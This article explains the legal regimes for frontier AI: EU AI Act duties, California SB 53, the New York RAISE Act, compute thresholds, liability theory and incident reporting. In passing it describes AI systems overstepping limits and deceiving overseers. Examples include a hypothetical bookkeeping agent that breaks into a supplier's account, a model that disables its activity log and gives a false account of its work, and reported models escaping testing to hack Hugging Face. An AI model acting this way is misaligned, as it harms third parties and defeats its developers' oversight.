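# Legal and regulatory frameworks for artificial general intelligence: development rules and liability

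## What the law of advanced AI consists of

The law of advanced AI consists of the statutes, court-made rules and government orders that govern companies building the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that determine who pays when these systems do harm. Much of it is new. The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024, California and New York followed with narrower laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Much older law also applies, above all the law of negligence, which covered AI companies before any legislature passed a law about them.

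The main laws in force define the models they cover without reference to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. US state laws apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU act reserves its heaviest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", identified by a similar computation test or by a decision of the European Commission. A developer's claim that it has or hasn't built AGI therefore does not affect whether these laws apply.

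### AGI and superintelligence as legal terms

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) appears in at least one enacted American statute. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee must write policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. (A Senate bill for a Pentagon committee, *S. 2604* (2025), would have put AGI in the committee's name.) The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. This omission matters little, because the section imposes no duties on developers and the Defense Department can study AGI without deciding exactly which systems qualify.

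A criminal ban needs a clearer threshold, and one bill shows how hard it is to set. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposal to prohibit artificial superintelligence permanently. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined the term to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both described the first part of the definition as covering systems that exceed human cognition.

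The two wordings cover different systems. A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is AGI by the usual definition, while "superintelligence" normally means something beyond it. On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the "match or exceed" wording would arguably have outlawed a product already on sale. The bill also covers systems with what it calls precursor characteristics. Roll Call reported that these include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Penalties would reach 20 years in prison in some cases. The bill remains a proposal, and Cappelletti reported in September that it was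 unlikely to pass Congress.

### Rules before harm and liability after it

Legal control of a risky activity takes two basic forms. *Ex ante* rules apply before harm occurs and require a company to take steps such as publishing a safety plan, submitting to an audit or obtaining a licence. A regulator can fine the company for a breach even if nobody was hurt. Liability applies *ex post*, after harm has occurred. An injured person sues, a court orders the responsible party to pay damages, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care in advance.

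A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature. A *tort* is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. The most general tort is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Judges made most American tort law case by case, separately in each of the fifty states, though legislatures can change it. Tort law matters here because of its breadth. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that every person and company owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract.

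An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a party that disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court. A *regulator's order* comes from a government agency using powers granted by statute. The agency usually does not need to win a lawsuit first, although the company can often challenge the order in court afterwards. One example is the US government's export control directive of 12 June 2026, which blocked non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. An *executive order* comes from a president or governor, who uses it mainly to direct the government's own agencies.

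The table lists the main instruments as of 6 December 2026. "Enacted" means that a measure has become law, though its duties may not have begun.

| Instrument | Date | Status | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, with more for those posing systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk |
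| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Enacted | Combines safety and incident-reporting duties with a state oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Enacted | Adds a mandatory independent audit of safety practices |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Sets general transparency and safety duties for AI businesses |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | July 2023 | In force since August 2023 | Regulate content, training data and security of services offered to the public |
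| EU Product Liability Directive | October 2024 | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software |

Only the last of these is mainly a liability law. The table has no matching row for the United States because its liability rules are in the case law and statutes of individual states. The three state AI laws in the table share enough definitions and core obligations that GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set. CSIS found that the EU act covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider range of harms than any of them.

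### Shavell's four considerations

The standard analysis of why the law uses both regulation and liability is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). It identifies four factors that decide which works better for a given activity: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

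*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out a small model that shows why these four matter. Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident would cause. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays for harm regardless of fault, the company bears exactly that sum, so it chooses the best level of care on its own. Negligence, the more common rule, leads to the same level of care if courts set the standard correctly. But it does less to limit how much of a risky activity a company undertakes, because a careful company does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

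A regulator that prescribes precautions has to know how they affect the risk, and a frontier developer knows far more about that than any agency does. It has seen the training data, the problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. But liability may also reduce this knowledge. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that they do not yet understand well.

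A developer cannot pay more in damages than it has in assets and insurance. Suppose an accident would cause $200 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would cut its probability from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. The precaution would prevent $200 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But a developer with $20 billion in assets and insurance would save only $20 million in expected damages, and on that calculation alone it would skip the precaution. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Safety regulation avoids this problem because it requires the precaution before any harm occurs, whether or not the company could pay for that harm.

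If victims can hold an injurer liable only with probability *q*, the injurer's expected liability for a harm *h* falls from *h* to *qh*. Courts could correct for this by multiplying damages by 1/*q*, provided they could estimate *q*. For a frontier developer, *q* may be low. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was.

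*Administrative cost.* Liability creates administrative costs only when harm occurs, while a regulator must pay inspectors every year. But each liability case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise puts the victims' share of tort awards at roughly half, compared with an estimated 85% under the US compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. The usual saving from liability looks small for frontier AI, since a regulator would have to supervise only a handful of companies.

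These points favour liability for moderate, traceable harms, and regulation for catastrophes and harms whose origin remains unknown. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and the threat of liability is weakened.

Legal scholars of AI mostly accept combining regulation with liability, but disagree about which should lead. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, and see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards. They value tort law because courts can judge new technology case by case, and because an industry will find many state courts harder to capture than one agency. Gabriel Weil, in a reply first published by Lawfare, argues that liability should lead. He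 sees the core problem as developers creating risks that other people bear, which liability addresses directly by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

In September 2024 Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that command-and-control regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 Ramakrishnan was calling robust rules before harm "urgently required", while still defending negligence as the best basis for lawsuits. Much of the dispute with Weil depends on a factual guess about how much of the danger lies in disasters too large for any developer to pay for. If most of it does, making developers pay after the harm achieves little unless the law also changes who must pay, or when.

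### From the developer to the injured stranger

Several parties usually stand between the training of a model and the person who gets hurt, though so far the injurer has been a single company. One example from van der Merwe and colleagues is a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. Suppose a *developer* trained this model, and a software firm *built a product on it*, a bookkeeping assistant. A wholesaler, the *deployer*, installed the assistant and connected it to its own payment systems. An employee, the *user*, told the assistant to improve the month's cash flow, and it broke into a supplier's account and moved the money. The supplier is the *injured third party*, which never had any agreement with the developer and may not know its name.

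The developer might blame the software firm for removing a step that required human approval. The software firm can blame the wholesaler for granting too much access, the wholesaler can blame the employee's vague instruction, and the employee can point out that they never asked for a theft. The supplier can sue any or all of them in tort, and the court must then decide what each did wrong and whether it caused the loss. The new state statutes largely avoid this problem because, as CSIS notes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place obligations on model developers alone.

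Whether existing liability law can handle such cases is uncertain, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a review of the evidence that draws on experts from more than 30 countries. Victims can already seek compensation under ordinary law, but proving a claim is difficult. A harm may be hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. AI agents add to the uncertainty because they carry out tasks with less human oversight. The report recommends no policy and does not estimate how often these obstacles would defeat a valid claim.

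Early lawsuits offer only partial guidance. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, among the first American suits over general-purpose models, families allege that chatbots contributed to the suicides of teenagers who used them. Those teenagers dealt directly with the company that ran the chatbot. The supplier in the bookkeeping example would have to trace the harm back through an employee's instruction and two businesses, the wholesaler and the software firm, to reach the developer.

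## Which models and developers the laws cover

Whether the new statutes cover a developer depends mainly on how much computation went into training its model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

Some laws and bills also apply a financial test, based on how much the model cost to train or how much the developer earns. Only the first three entries in the table are law.

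| Law or bill | Status | Which models it covers | When heavier duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | General-purpose models, roughly those above 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP, or by Commission designation |
| California SB 53 | In force | General models above 10^26 FLOP | Developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | As in California, with a link to New York | As in California |
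| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost; some fine-tuned models | No revenue test |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Bill | Models costing over $5 million, from developers spending over $100 million a year | No revenue test |

### The European tests

For the EU's lower tier, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model with about a billion parameters, trained on a large dataset, reaches that level. The threshold is only indicative, and it comes from guidelines that do not bind the courts. Models that only transcribe speech or forecast the weather fall outside the rules even if they exceed it, and a model below it may be covered if its abilities are unusually broad.

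The act itself sets the threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute. It presumes that a model above that threshold matches the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but its duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument.

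The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how widely people use it in the EU, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a developer may still be covered if it keeps its model in-house.

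### The American tests, and South Korea's

SB 53 applies to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls such a model a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer" and must make some basic disclosures. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has considerably more obligations.

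The revenue test does not count investment, so a start-up that had raised $2 billion and sold nothing could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and still be exempt from the heavier duties.

New York copied these definitions almost word for word. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* identifies two differences in scope: New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities' academic research. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses the same computation and revenue tests, according to CSIS. Illinois's SB 315 shares core definitions with the California and New York laws, including their measure of catastrophic harm.

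South Korea's AI Basic Act also imposes safety duties based on a system's cumulative training computation, but it leaves the threshold to a presidential decree.

### A worked example

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training computation with a standard formula:

C = 6ND

Here *C* is the computation in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the factor of 6. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* counts only the active ones.

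Take a model with 5×10^11 active parameters and 2×10^13 tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (5×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 6×10^25 FLOP

This is six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but well below the American one. Suppose the developer then spends another 5×10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. The total rises to 1.1×10^26. The model is now a frontier model under SB 53, because the statute adds to the original run "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Gluck notes that New York's law counts computation the same way.

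This model's total is only 10% over the threshold, so how the computation is counted matters. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists what a developer must count under the EU's rules. Computation used to generate synthetic training data counts, even if the developer later discards the data. Failed experiments, evaluations and the training of auxiliary models do not count. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%. California's definitions include no comparable counting method or margin of error, and a 30% error would put this model's total anywhere between about 0.8×10^26 and 1.4×10^26 FLOP.

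### Modified and open-weight models

The answer changes if a second company does the reinforcement learning. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model itself becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. In the example that is 2×10^25 FLOP, so the second company qualifies. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that cannot know or estimate the original figure compares its computation with a third of the legal threshold instead. Because the original model posed systemic risk, the second company takes on all the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it would only have to document its own changes.

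California's statute seems to leave a gap when one company builds on another's model. It defines a frontier developer by how much computation "the person has used". If one company trains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and a second modifies it with another 5×10^25, the total exceeds the 10^26 threshold. On a plain reading, the finished product is then a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. A court might avoid that result by adding the original run to the second company's total, since the statute's counting rule refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model".

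Most modifications are far smaller than this. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, so whoever does it usually won't take on a developer's duties in either place. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and alter. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

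The EU act gives open-source developers a limited exemption. They do not have to write technical documentation for authorities or for companies building on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, or if its licence forbids commercial use or caps the number of users. The exemption also excludes models that pose systemic risk, so the largest open-weight models do not qualify.

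SB 53's definitions make no exception for open-weight models. "Deploy" includes making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing a model's weights counts as deployment.

### The harms that count

Passing a computation test makes a developer subject to the law. A separate definition of harm then determines which risks it must manage. In California, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the following:

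- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that is already public in similar form. New York's definition is identical. Gluck notes that an earlier New York draft would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a stricter causal test that the legislature dropped.

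The bookkeeping assistant that broke into a supplier's account would meet the description of unsupervised theft, but the loss would be far less than $1 billion. Ten thousand such thefts might together exceed that sum, but they still might not qualify unless a court treated them as one incident.

The EU sets no minimum number of victims. Its definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, covers foreseeable harm that can spread at scale, whether to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to CSIS, the "serious incidents" that developers must report can include a single death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to the environment. A model that helped an employer discriminate against thousands of job applicants could therefore raise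 a question of systemic risk under EU law but not under SB 53.

### How many models exceed the lines

The latest dated count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training computation of notable models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

These figures are less certain than they appear. An undated Epoch table, whose newest entries are from mid-2025, lists 33 models above 10^25, although Epoch labels ten of those estimates speculative. Epoch estimates GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25, which would put it outside the American definition, and Claude Opus 4, which is not among the three models CSIS names, at 1.5×10^26. Developers often publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch infers many figures from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor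 of 2.2. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the law applies to a model near a threshold.

The number of models above the compute thresholds is rising. In an earlier projection, Epoch AI expected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. A category meant for the few most capable models would then include many well behind the frontier.

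### Whether computation is the right test

The case for computation thresholds is mainly practical. A developer chooses the size of its model and dataset before training begins, so it can work out by then whether a law will apply. A high threshold also avoids burdening small firms. Epoch infers from Anthropic's comments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used an estimated 3.4×10^25 FLOP, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A company without that kind of budget is unlikely to exceed the American threshold by accident.

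Computation measures danger only indirectly, and the relationship between them changes. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1×10^25 in two years, far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. A commentator quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons considered the threshold both too broad and too narrow, because large numbers of models probably exceed it and the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that frontier capabilities can take less computation.

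Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to stay below a computation threshold. An earlier version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation. The legislature removed the clause, and CSIS suggests a good reason for this, which is that a rule naming one technique does not cover the next one. Computation used when a model runs is even harder to cover. Reasoning models improve their answers by using more computation on each question, and none of it counts towards a training threshold. Epoch does not estimate these models' training computation from benchmark scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold for them.

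When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that a law focused on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Epoch's search found no publicly disclosed biology model above even 10^25 FLOP, which gives some support to the worry about coverage. But the objection applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, because that law uses the same 10^26 figure and covers only general models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

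One version of SB 1047, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have covered a model only if its training run used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market rates for cloud computing when training began. As computing gets cheaper, a run of 10^26 FLOP will eventually cost less than $100 million, and the cost test would then exclude new models of that size.

Legislators can instead change the threshold. The Commission must adjust the EU threshold when technology makes this necessary, but there is no agreement on what to do. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Raising it would remove ageing models from the top tier but would not address efficient ones. The Commission had still not committed to an update by April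 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Testing capabilities directly would address the objections better, since a dangerous model would count however its developer had made it. But the results arrive only after the developer has built the model, and someone has to decide which tests matter. The EU's combination looks like the most sensible of the existing designs. It uses computation as a first filter, lets the developer rebut the presumption, and allows the Commission to designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Its weakness is that designation depends on the Commission noticing the model and acting. An internal note from early 2026 listed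 the threshold review among the year's priorities but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

A law can also regulate the company instead of the model. SB 53 does this in part through its revenue test, though only for developers that have already crossed the computation threshold. Michigan's bill goes further. If a developer spends more than $100 million a year on computation for its models, the bill would cover any of them that cost over $5 million, including small or distilled ones. This would include a well-funded start-up with no revenue, but not a specialist laboratory that spent $20 million on a single dangerous biology model.

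## What developers must publish, assess and report

The laws on frontier models mostly let developers decide how to manage the risks, but require them to write those decisions down, follow them and report certain incidents to the government. For example, suppose the developer of the model in the worked example above, which was trained with 1.1×10^26 FLOP, earns more than $500 million a year and plans to release the model in California, New York and the EU in March 2027.

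All three sets of rules will apply by then. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, although JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives the date as 1 July 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53.

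Article 53 of the EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of all general-purpose models. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act gives little detail on how to do this. A voluntary Code of Practice provides more, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the Article 55 duties.

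### During training: the safety framework

The first major document is the safety framework. SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish one on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using the model internally. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, so this duty appears to apply even before release.

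The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York requires the framework to cover the same topics, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires more. Signatories must define tiers of systemic risk, justify the level of risk they will accept and describe the safeguards each tier requires. They must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

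Under the Code, the developer must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission that the model meets the test for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If our developer notified the Commission on Monday 2 November 2026, it had to approve the framework by 30 November and hand it over by 7 December at the latest.

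The Code requires quick evaluations during training, at points the developer has chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of computation. The developer must also complete a full assessment before release. This involves identifying the systemic risks, analysing them and deciding whether each is acceptable. If any is not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

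California and New York do not prescribe such a process, but they require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state's Office of Emergency Services, while in New York the regulator has to agree.

### At release: the model's own report

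In both states the developer must publish a *transparency report* no later than the day it deploys the model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can put this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model. Neither state has to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

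The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Neither statute sets up routine state checks of the redacted passages.

The Code's equivalent is a *Model Report*, written mainly for the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, what safety margin the developer allowed and under what conditions the argument would fail. It must include all the evaluation results that matter for understanding those risks. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see what the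 model did instead of relying on a score. The developer must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The developer can redact the AI Office's copy of the report only where national security law justifies it. The report is due by release, though the AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. The developer must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines the safety argument. A signatory publishes only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

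Article 53 adds administrative duties that have little to do with catastrophic risk. The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The European Commission offers a standard form for the documentation.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. Large developers share the cost of running the office.

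### Reportable incidents

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. It is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

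The last category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer need not report a model that lies in a test that gives it a reason to. The developer may have to report a model that switches off its activity log during ordinary programming work and then gives a false account of what it did, even if nobody was hurt. But the developer must first conclude that the episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and it will usually be the only party with the evidence.

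The other three categories require actual harm, which leaves out some serious events. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have to report it under the first category only if someone was injured. The gap became a political issue in 2026 after OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by August it wanted a stronger version, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

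The EU's list is broader, and its deadlines depend on the type of harm.

| Rules | What has happened | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
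| California and New York | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovering the risk | Appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
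| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Same |

The EU deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These periods come from the Code, while Article 55 requires only that reports arrive "without undue delay". The Commission issued a standard form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

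When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer notices gaps in the model's activity log on 1 March 2027. By noon on 3 March, the team has enough evidence to reasonably believe that the model deceived it in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, and an internal review confirms this on 10 March. New York's deadline is noon on 6 March, four days before the review ends. California's is 18 March if the developer "discovered" the incident on 3 March, or 25 March if discovery means confirmation, and the statute doesn't specify which. The Code might not require an incident report, because nobody was harmed and no system was breached. But the developer would have to update its Model Report if the episode counts as a near miss that weakens its safety argument.

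The public won't see these state reports, since both statutes exempt them from public-records law. California's Office of Emergency Services must instead publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must do the same from 2028. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the published information may have to be very general to conceal which company it concerns.

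### Employees who raise the alarm

Because a developer decides whether an incident qualifies, its employees may be the only other check on that decision. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors every quarter.

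In court, the employee has to show that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action against them. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This demanding standard makes the protection fairly strong for the employees it covers.

California's AI law protects few whistleblowers because it covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who happens to find falsified test results would probably not qualify and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow scope to late amendments.

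The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection, so employees in New York can rely only on the state's general law. In Europe, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the Code lists a policy of not retaliating as an example of a healthy risk culture. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting considered the existing protection limited. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the text, they asked for a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. The Commission opened one in November 2025.

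### The legal status of the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, while other companies must show this another way. Signing offers no immunity, because Samwald and colleagues write that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The practical benefit is that signatories know in advance what the AI Office expects to see.

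By August 2025, signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act bind it too.

The Commission's power to enforce both articles began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", that left the core duties in Articles 53 and 55 in place. It dealt mainly with other parts of the act, above all the timetable for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring.

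### Penalties

In California, a large frontier developer risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A violation can be a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the developer's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't, because the penalty clause does not mention them.

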